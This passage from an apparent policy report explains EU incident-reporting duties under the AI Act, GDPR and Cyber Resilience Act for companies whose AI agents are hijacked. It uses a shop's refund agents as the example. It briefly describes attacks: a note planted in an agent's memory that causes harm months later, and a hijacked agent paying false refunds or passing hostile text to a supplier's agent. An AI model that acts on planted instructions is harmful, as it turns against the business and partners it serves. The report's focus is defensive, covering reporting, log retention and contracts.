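The reporting duty therefore depends on harm, not compromise, as Pustozerova and colleagues emphasise. An attacker could control an agent for months and its provider would have nothing to report under this rule, while a harmful malfunction counts even if nobody attacked the system. The shop's refund agents are probably not high-risk, and a £900 loss would hardly be serious harm to property.

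Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The first report may be incomplete.

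Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This could conflict with an urgent need to clean an agent's memory. Sending a first report quickly and keeping copies of the original state should make the conflict manageable.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it is unclear which providers the duty binds. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

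The same postponement affects the rules on logs. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require high-risk systems to record logs throughout their lifetime and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. The articles do not specify fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Six months may also be too short for a slow attack. If somebody plants a note in an agent's memory in January and it first causes harm in August, a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period may have deleted the record of where the note came from.

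### Who must tell whom

Other EU duties may apply to the same incident, some even without serious harm. The table lists the main ones, using the GDPR text adopted in 2016.

| Law | Who tells whom | What triggers the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A vendor that handles personal data for another company tells that company | A breach of personal data | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | The company responsible for the data tells the data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours for the authority |
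| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of software or a connected device tells the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for the first warning |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider tells the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider tells the national authority | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days |

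The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). Under the AI Act, some providers of high-risk systems report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly where the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

If a thief uses the chat service's token to copy the shop's customer records, the chat company must tell the shop, and the shop must normally tell the data protection authority. Both duties apply whether or not the chat service uses AI. If a hijacked support agent pays out a false refund without exposing anyone's data, the shop may have nothing to report under any of these laws.

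The duties also leave gaps between companies. If the hijacked support agent sends hostile text to a supplier's agent, none of the rules in the table clearly requires the shop to warn the supplier, which may be the next victim. Companies can close this gap by contract. SANS advises them to plan for a breach that begins inside a vendor, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. In the Hugging Face case, credentials, an account name and a server name were enough to connect the two investigations, so the shop's contract could require the chat company to hand over such details within a day, along with the times of any suspicious queries.

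Companies may still hesitate to report if they fear blame or the loss of trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that the AI Act take a similar approach to European aviation law, which has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details from reports and protects the people who make them. This could also encourage companies to report failed attacks, which the harm-based duty does not cover.
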